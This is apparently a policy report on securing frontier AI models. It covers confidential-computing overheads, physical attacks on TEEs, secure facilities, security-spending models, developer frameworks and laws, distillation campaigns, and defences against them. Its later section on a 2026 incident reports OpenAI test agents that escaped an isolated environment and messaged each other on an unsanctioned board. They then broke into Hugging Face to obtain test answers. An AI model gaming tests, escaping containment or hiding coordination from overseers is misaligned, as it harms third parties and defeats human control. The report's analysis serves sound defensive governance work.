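### Why software matters more than model size

An 8-billion-parameter model lost more than a third of its speed, while one almost 30 times as large lost about 3 per cent. The arithmetic inside the accelerator takes almost no extra time. The delays come from communication between chips, and the amount of communication depends on the software.

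The processor controls the accelerator by sending it instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. With a 9-billion-parameter model on standard software, the processor sent about 185 instructions for every round of tokens, so protection added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence on the accelerator and replaying it with one command. In an artificial test, this method cut the extra time from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

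Another delay comes from reading back each finished token. Normally the processor prepares the next step while the token is being copied, but the protected route makes it wait. Moving the copying to a separate worker program removes most of the wait. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found the same bottleneck on two quite different Blackwell machines, which suggests that the protected route causes it, not the accelerator.

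Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators. This is why eight chips lost more speed than four in the table, and why training, in which chips constantly exchange data, slows down more than answering questions does. Short answers also slow down more than long ones. On the MiniMax model, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 per cent for answers of 2,048, although single runs varied by about two points.

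Suppose the accelerators in the fictional deployment cost $100 million a year. Making up for a 3 per cent slowdown takes about 3.1 per cent more accelerators, or $3.1 million a year, while a 35 per cent slowdown takes 54 per cent more, or $54 million. A large company can therefore hire several engineers to adapt the software and still save a great deal.

Those engineers will have a harder job than usual, because protected accelerators turn off the tools that show where a program spends its time. These tools are turned off because they could leak secrets. Loading the model also takes longer. A one-terabyte model split evenly across eight accelerators would take 36 seconds to load at the slowest rate Asad and Grunseid measured, instead of about 2.4 seconds. The delay hardly matters unless the company restarts its machines often.

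### Attackers who can touch the machine

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secrets from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. With the secrets from an Intel machine they could forge attestation, so a key server might send an unprotected machine the key to the weights.

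The equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack is therefore within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1 (amateurs), but they would still have to get into the data centre.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the weakness requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update won't be enough. Until that hardware changes, closely guarded data centres are safer because the attacker has to install something on the machine. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that key servers accept attestation only from particular processors known to be in secure buildings.

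A company that rents machines in a well-guarded building gets good protection against remote intruders and administrators who only have a login, but much less against a dishonest operator whose staff can open the server. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, so current processors don't meet them unless they are in a secure building. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance close to that of unprotected models on its newer Rubin chips. Buyers should wait for the same tests with protection on and off before relying on that claim, and should ask about physical attacks separately.

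### Secure buildings

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars, but he doesn't say how much of that would pay for security. The data centre in the Emirates that Iran threatened is a $30 billion project and wasn't designed for SL5, so much of Nevo's sum may go on the chips, power and cooling that any large AI data centre needs.

Nevo wants the US government to own these facilities and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. He would start with a feasibility study and small prototypes that run models but don't train them. A prototype could also host a model that turned out, after training, to be too important to leave in an ordinary data centre.

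Guards and escorts probably add little to the total cost. Keeping two authorised people in the protected area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten employees. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $2.5 million a year. The greater expense is researchers having to adapt their work to the security rules.

### Time lost by researchers

Thiergart and colleagues would require every office on an SL5 network to meet the data centre's standards, which rules out working from home. Researchers also couldn't look things up on the internet from a computer on that network. Staff with the most access would face restrictions even after leaving the company. Some good researchers will refuse these terms and join a rival.

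Vetting causes delays, and Nevo says that proper screening of AI staff may also require changes to employment law, for which the rules at American nuclear plants provide a precedent.

Under the SL5 draft, new outside data must also stay in isolation until automated tests and human reviewers have checked it for hidden attacks, such as text meant to corrupt a model in training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably detects a sophisticated attacker's work, so a company could accept the delay and still let an attack through.

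Security procedures can take up a lot of staff time, which doesn't appear on an invoice. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 researchers each lose half an hour a day to approvals and escorts. The company would lose as much work as 31 full-time employees do. If the whole research programme slowed in proportion, by about 6 per cent, a nine-month project would finish 17 days late. A company could measure its own losses by timing how long staff wait for approval.

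### Paying early for what takes years to build

The SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months is realistic only for a company that already has the parts that take a long time to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features. The task force therefore wants companies to pay for those parts before they know whether they will need them. A company may never move its model into the shielded building, but it will have the option if the model proves dangerous or the threat grows.

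IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based on interviews with and input from 21 experts, says that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and that some features have to be there from the outset.

Suppose the early work costs $300 million, and a company that skips it would take two years longer to reach SL5 if it came to need it. If each of those years carried a 5 per cent chance of a $10 billion theft that SL5 would have stopped, the delay would cost $1 billion on average. The early work is worth paying for if the chance of needing SL5 is above 30 per cent.

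The main argument against paying early is that the company may build the wrong thing. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what would stop an OC5 attacker, and accelerators change faster than buildings. A sensible compromise is to spend first on designs, prototypes and talks with chip makers, which cost far less than a finished site and address the parts with the longest waits.

### How much to spend in total

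The best-known model of security spending is from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). It treats security like any other investment and looks for the spending that maximises

(v − S(z)) × L − z

Here v is the chance of a breach without extra spending, z is the extra spending, S(z) is the chance of a breach after that spending, and L is the loss from a breach. The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, for two broad classes of the function S, the best amount to spend is never more than vL/e, or about 37 per cent of vL, the expected loss without extra spending.

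Take a company with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, and suppose that

S(z) = 0.05 / (1 + z/$10 million)

The expected loss is $500 million a year. The first $10 million of spending halves it, saving $250 million, but the second $10 million saves only another $83 million. The best amount satisfies

(1 + z/$10 million)² = $500 million/$10 million = 50

This gives spending of about $61 million a year, which cuts the chance of a breach from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. That spending is 12 per cent of the expected loss, far below the limit of 37 per cent, or $184 million.

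*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit that L is the loss to the firm. If the loss to society, including the harm to other people, is $100 billion, the right-hand side of the equation becomes 500 and the best spending rises to about $214 million. A company that counts only its own losses will stop at $61 million, because the additional $153 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $48 million a year, even though it would reduce society's by about $480 million.

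IAPS and Nevo both expect companies to underinvest for this reason. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war. The flaw wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments help pay for measures that companies can't justify commercially.

### Where the model fails for rare catastrophes

The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024), which promotes the model, describes the model's assumptions as few, basic and realistic. The assumption that no company can reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero is surely right. Others are much less realistic when applied to the theft of a dangerous AI model.

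To work out how much to spend, the company needs to know the chance of a breach and how spending changes it. A shop can estimate both from years of records of stolen card numbers, but nobody has a count of attempts to steal model weights. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when one number in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Best spending a year |
|---|---|
| None | $61 million |
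| The yearly chance of theft is 0.5%, not 5% | $12 million |
| The yearly chance of theft is 20% | $131 million |
| It takes $100 million, not $10 million, to halve the risk | $124 million |
| The loss is $100 billion | $214 million |

Experts could easily disagree by this much, so the calculation can't determine the budget. It is more useful for finding which disagreement matters most.

The model also treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $500 million. That is reasonable for a company that suffers many small breaches and can average them out, but not for a breach that would bankrupt the company or kill thousands of people. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a breach like that.

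This model also leaves out how attackers react to the spending. A criminal who finds one company well defended may try another, which makes the spending look effective even if the total number of thefts stays the same. A state that wants a particular AI model may respond by spending more itself.

The 37 per cent limit also assumes that protection increases gradually with spending. An isolated building may provide little protection until it is finished and a great deal afterwards. It can be worth spending almost the whole expected loss on such a defence. If an SL5 facility cost $2 billion a year for ten years, and cheaper measures couldn't stop a determined state, it would be worth building for a society that expected to lose $5 billion a year without it, but not for a company that expected to lose $500 million a year. This is the best argument for Nevo's view that such a building needs government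 support.

### How long does a protected lead last?

The loss from a theft also depends on how soon the thief could have got a similar model for free. Suppose open-weight models match a company's best model nine months after its launch. A thief gains nine months by stealing it on the first day, but only one month by stealing it after eight. The average gain is four and a half months. If the $10 billion loss assumed a full year's advantage, and the harm is proportional to the length of the advantage, the loss falls to $3.75 billion and the best spending falls from $61 million to about $33 million.

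On this view, expensive protection is poor value because a secure building takes years to finish, while each model in it is ahead for only a few months. Distillation can shorten that lead further, and so can the security rules meant to protect it, which delayed work by 17 days in the example of the slower research programme.

If security made a hosted model much slower or more expensive, some users would probably download a free model that nobody monitors. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how people choose between supervised and unsupervised ways of using AI as the relative costs change, and examines when a policy meant to steer them makes uncontrolled spread worse.

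The argument for paying to protect model weights is that companies keep releasing new models. By the time free models catch up with one model, its successor is already ahead, so a thief with lasting access would always have the latest version. A lead of a few months can also be very useful to defenders. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its owner can help other companies fix them before criminals have a similar model. The lead could also grow if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

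The lead would matter even more if AI begins to automate AI research, which is the main situation Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. A company whose model improves its own successor could turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one, and a thief who stole the model could do the same. Some benefits don't depend on the lead. Protection against tampering is just as valuable when free models are close behind, and confidential computing keeps customers' prompts private whichever model they use.

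Confidential computing with adapted software seems worthwhile on either view, because it reduces output by only a few per cent and protects customers as well as weights. SL5 buildings are worth the money only if a theft would do enormous harm before free models caught up. That is doubtful for most models now on sale, but much more plausible for an internal model that can do AI research by itself.

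## Who sets the requirements, and who checks them?

A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting a dangerous model, which is a good reason for someone else to set its security requirements. But AI companies have written most of the detailed requirements themselves. Laws in Europe and the United States now make developers publish such requirements, but largely let the developers decide how strong the protection should be.

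### The developers' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links protection to what a model can do. Each company tests its models for certain dangerous abilities, and once a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires a set of protections. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025; and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

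| Developer | What the model can do | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better |
| Anthropic | Stand in for the scarce experts needed to create novel ones | ASL-3 or better, with SL4 as a recommendation for the industry |
| Anthropic | Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research projects on stronger security, with SL4 as a recommendation for the industry |
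| OpenAI | Reach "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A list of security controls |
| OpenAI | Reach "Critical" ability in one of these | No further development until OpenAI has defined a sufficient standard |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 |
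| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of an AI research team | SL4 |

Anthropic is the most specific about attackers. For known weapons, it considers individuals and small teams. For novel weapons, it describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For the automated research threshold, it includes the most capable states among the attackers and recommends controls on insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. However, its own ASL-3 standard leaves out sophisticated insiders.

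Google DeepMind's framework identifies attackers indirectly, by citing RAND's security levels. Security level 2 (SL2) leaves out criminal syndicates and insiders, so the framework doesn't call for protection against them until a model can speed up AI research.

OpenAI's framework lists kinds of control, such as access management and monitoring, but doesn't specify a RAND security level. OpenAI tightened its requirements in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Applying the requirements before release makes sense because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists.

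OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allow for the possibility that their rivals will be less careful, though Anthropic used to sound much stricter. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind treats its security levels partly as recommendations for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do separately from what it recommends for the whole industry, and SL4 appears only in the recommendations.

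Anthropic said that one company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. The new policy adds that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

This argument is convincing for SL5, but Anthropic also moved the less demanding SL4 to the recommendations. Reaching SL4 may cost too much for a company acting alone while its rivals spend less, but RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that.

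The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. A requirement that depends on a threshold is difficult to enforce when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

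In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

They still worry that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny, and a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which the company admits high risk but defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may use Anthropic's rewrite of its own as an excuse to weaken theirs.

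The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its measures if competitors did not match them. Still, Anthropic used to start with strong protections that it could lower. It now starts with weaker ones and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead.

On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would probably not keep. They also suggest promises the company could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. These seem well worth asking for, because they would be a small burden on the company and outsiders could check some of them.

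### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

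The rewrite hasn't stopped Anthropic from choosing to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. It accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The larger weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume.

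The policy contains one firm promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since leading American developers are often only a few months apart, the promise may rarely apply.

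### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify which attackers that protection must stop.

The EU's code of practice for these models is closer to RAND's method. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply. Signatories must write a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A company could therefore leave out foreign intelligence services if it doesn't expect them to target it. The code also asks for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks.

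California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't specify which insiders the defences must stop, though they could range from a bored employee to a foreign spy on staff.

SB 53 also lets California seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this document is weaker than the main policy. The models a foreign government would most want to steal are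 probably those used inside the company, and Calvin also complains that the document contains nothing binding about them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable protection against unauthorised access and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028.

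Federal law could still replace parts of these state rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden so much state law that thezvi doubted it would be better than no bill. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable.

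*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the rewrite of that policy, says one early hope for company policies was that lawmakers would treat them as a floor for regulation. That has happened only in part. The California law requires a large developer to have a framework and follow it, but doesn't stop the developer from replacing it with a weaker one.

### NIST's drafts and the gaps in older standards

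NIST is drafting more detailed guidance, Special Publication 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), which was open for public comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. Private companies can use it voluntarily.

The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone contains the gateway that receives users' requests, so one set of monitors there can look for jailbreaks, distillation and overload. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend checking the identity of every user and device continuously, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They want a person to approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into service.

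These are suggestions for later guidelines, and an auditor could not pass or fail a company on them. The draft mentions state-sponsored attackers and industrial spies but doesn't rank them or match defences to each. It also covers only the computing environment, because NIST has left the buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project.

NIST's other project adapts its existing catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, through control overlays. An overlay selects, adds or reinterprets controls for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing separate overlays for uses such as generative AI, AI agents and AI development.

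FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by an American think tank, supports the same approach. It compares widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a data centre that trains AI models for a single owner. It finds that the standards work well for the environments their authors had in mind, but that AI training differs in several ways:

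- **Traffic.** Ordinary defences inspect data as it enters or leaves. In a training cluster, huge amounts of data pass between accelerators, where there is often nowhere to inspect it.
- **Checkpoints.** Operators regularly save a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and the standards don't protect these copies well enough.
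- **Management systems.** An intruder who controls the equipment that administers the servers can spread damage across the whole cluster.
- **Incidents.** Security teams have no shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft or the sabotage of a training run.

Until a dedicated standard exists, FAI recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where they don't fit. A public AI service would need its own gap analysis, because FAI studied training sites, which don't have to send answers to millions of customers.

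### Why availability gets less attention

The next table compares how far each of these sources covers the three threats. "Disruption" means loss of the AI service itself, not damage that someone causes to others by using the model.

| Source | Attackers it names | Jailbreaks | Theft | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | From small teams to top states | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's framework | None for its security controls | Yes | Yes | No |
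| Google DeepMind's framework | RAND's classes, through SL2 to SL4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | Through a general duty to reduce risk | Yes | Partly, through protection of infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Insiders and non-state outsiders at least | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Through the developer's own measures | Yes | No |
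| Guo and Tomlinson | Several types, unranked | Yes | Yes | Yes, except power and cooling |
| FAI | States and sophisticated insiders | No | Yes | Sabotage and recovery of training |

Availability gets less attention, especially from developers, whose frameworks set no limit on downtime. The main reason is probably that these frameworks are about catastrophes. A stolen model might help someone kill thousands, while losing a chatbot for a day is a nuisance for most people.

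Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to prevent outages. A customer who can't use the service notices at once and may switch to a rival, but the victims of a jailbreak or theft may never have been customers. Other rules also address some of the risk of outages. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data centre companies to plan for business continuity, for example with backups. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, also mention backups and redundancy.

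The case for availability rules will become stronger if essential services come to depend on a few AI providers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other sectors, describes how this happened with electricity. In 1965 a failure that began in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States. The industry set up voluntary reliability standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

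### Self-reports and outside review

Most checking of AI companies still begins with what they publish about themselves. Under its new policy, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it continues to develop and release its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on its limitations and a review of one risk assessment by Claude. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

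Anthropic also assesses its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the results of its bounties for biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The test is sensible, but Anthropic designed, ran and graded it.

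Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when a model can automate AI research and the company has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Otherwise, it must do so only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, demands a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. They can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential details.

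A separate outside review examines about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess the results of those procedures, so a company could pass and still have weights that a criminal gang could steal.

Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, check for jailbreaks more directly. They have published much less about theft. To test protection against theft in the same way, a government team would have to try to reach the weights, with the company's permission and a realistic budget.

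### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health rules

Mitch and colleagues studied American security regimes in other industries for lessons. They argue that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Several regimes struggled because they fell short on at least one of these.

| Sector | How the regime works | Problem |
|---|---|---|
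| Nuclear power | The government licenses operators and requires safeguards | The study gives no comparable failure |
| Chemicals | Risky sites write a security plan, and the government reviews it | Cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update, and legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Health records | A government office audits and investigates | Investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose sharply |
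| Payment cards | The industry sets detailed rules and uses outside scans | Some scanners missed known flaws, so insecure firms received certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Outside assessors examine providers before approval | Delays led some agencies to use services without approval |

The health example suggests that a new law may not solve the problem, because at one point the office had only 60 investigators for the whole country. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but it would need people who understand both accelerators and foreign intelligence services, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

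The rules for chemical sites are the closest match to the AI frameworks. They applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each site had to meet 18 security goals but could choose how, so a university laboratory didn't need the same fence as a factory. AI frameworks base their requirements on a model's abilities instead of a quantity of chemicals. But nobody can measure whether a model can help a novice make a weapon as reliably as an inspector can weigh a tank of chlorine.

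Detailed rules are easier to check than broad goals. One security manager said the strict rules for handling classified information were also easier to follow, because they left little room for doubt. Other experts warned that companies treat such rules as boxes to tick. For model weights, combining a checklist with testing seems best. An auditor can use the SL3 checklist to confirm that basic controls exist, and professional attackers can then test whether those controls work together.

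Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of governing AI security.

| Approach | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for sale to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

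These ratings are judgements. The researchers found too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

Enforced standards still seem the right choice for models whose theft could cause a catastrophe, because the other options depend on companies volunteering. But enforced standards would need a new act of Congress. Approval for federal use could begin sooner, since the government can set conditions for what it buys. It would also give companies a commercial reason to allow audits. But a developer that didn't want government customers could ignore it, however dangerous its model.

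## What do requirements built from a list of threats miss?

Regulators can only enforce requirements that somebody has thought to write. Two events in 2026 exposed dangers that requirements about jailbreaks, weight theft and disruption cover poorly. US agencies accused Chinese companies of using American models' answers to copy the models, and OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company.

### Copying a model without touching its weights

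A rival can copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on a very large number of the first model's answers. A requirement to protect the weights doesn't cover this method, called distillation. The copy isn't exact, and the rival needs a fairly good model to start from, but it can choose questions that teach the skills it most wants.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for a model's answers. A rival can train on them directly, extract the model's step-by-step reasoning, have the model remove errors from other training data, or have it grade a weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Grading may need very little text, since a grade can be a single word.

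*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint September warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Tom's Hardware reports that China has rejected such claims.

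In their warning, the agencies include GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5's release that August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1, or the list may contain mistakes. The general accusation has more support, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported campaigns of this kind, though Google didn't name the companies.

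Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three of the companies. CNAS cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that these contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 contained only 6.4 billion tokens.

The fictional deployment produces 6.4 billion tokens in less than two hours. A rival that took 1 per cent of its output would collect that many in just over a week, whereas smuggling out the weights at the same rate would take 289 days. The egress cap doesn't help, because customers' answers have to pass through it. Limits on each account don't help much either. CNAS describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If each account were allowed 1 million tokens a day, the network could collect 6.4 billion in under eight hours.

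RAND's 2024 list of attack vectors included distillation, but a company can still miss it by writing a requirement only about who can reach the weights, because distillation uses a model's outputs instead. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues count those outputs as an asset that needs separate protection. Other lists are out of date. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the firms' campaigns also used techniques that MITRE's ATLAS collection doesn't cover, including transfer stations and pools of premium accounts.

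### Limits of technical defences against distillation

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly change the answers those accounts receive, and share information with cloud companies and resellers. Help Net Security lists some signs, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits. A provider can then limit the reasoning in its answers or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the customer.

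Secretly downgrading the answers given to suspicious customers could harm honest ones. A hospital that sorts records overnight may look suspicious because it uses its account around the clock, and it would have no way of knowing that its answers had become worse. Many people also distil models legitimately. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) points out that Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. It would be fairer to ask a suspicious customer for identification first and reserve secret downgrades for accounts with strong evidence against them.

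Sharing information also conflicts with privacy. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it doesn't show their prompts or answers to the model's developer. CNAS notes that a developer may therefore be unable to detect someone distilling its model through Amazon.

Providers can make some kinds of distillation much harder. Many hide a model's reasoning because it is especially useful for training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers recovered this hidden reasoning 54.0 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. This is a large improvement if outside testers can confirm it, but anyone who pays can still get the model's final answers and grades.

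RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. Rough arithmetic supports this. At $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens cost $4 million. If defences raised the price tenfold, a rival would pay $40 million, still far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gives as the cost of a large training run.

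RAND therefore suggests that governments may need broader policy tools. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants sanctions against companies that commit fraud on an industrial scale, not a ban on distillation. A ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn the answers it receives into training data.

Safeguards against jailbreaks provide some protection, since a refusal withholds training data as well as help. However, OpenAI warns that a model trained on another model's harmless coding answers may also learn skills useful for cyberattacks. The new model may have none of the original's safeguards, so securing the original's weights does not guarantee that a dangerous ability stays under the company's control.

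### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model for internal use only. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company ran them as agents in an isolated environment. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The agents could still reach an internal server that stored software packages. In May, agents used it in unexpected ways to send each other messages. In early July, agents broke into it and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software to get onto the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face.

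OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's own investigation found about 17,600 hostile actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. When one approach failed, the agents tried another. The only customer content they opened was the test solutions, stored in five datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, found that more than 1,000 agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*.

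OpenAI had assumed that the test environment would contain whatever ran inside it. Once the agents got out through the shared server, nothing else stopped them in time. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of each other.

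The usual requirements would not have covered this incident, because no user had jailbroken the models, nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights, and the main victim was another company. RAND's attacker classes also fit badly, because they describe people with budgets who are trying to steal something from the company, whereas these attackers were the company's own models trying to do well on a test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Both descriptions seem right, since better training might have made the agents less inclined to cheat, and better isolation would have stopped them even if they tried.

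### Adding models to the list of attackers

A company could add its own models to the list of threats. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) already includes misaligned AI agents among the main attackers, along with states, insiders and terrorists. Thiergart and colleagues argue that most defences against states would also work against such models, and they leave measures specific to the models to a later version of the SL5 draft.

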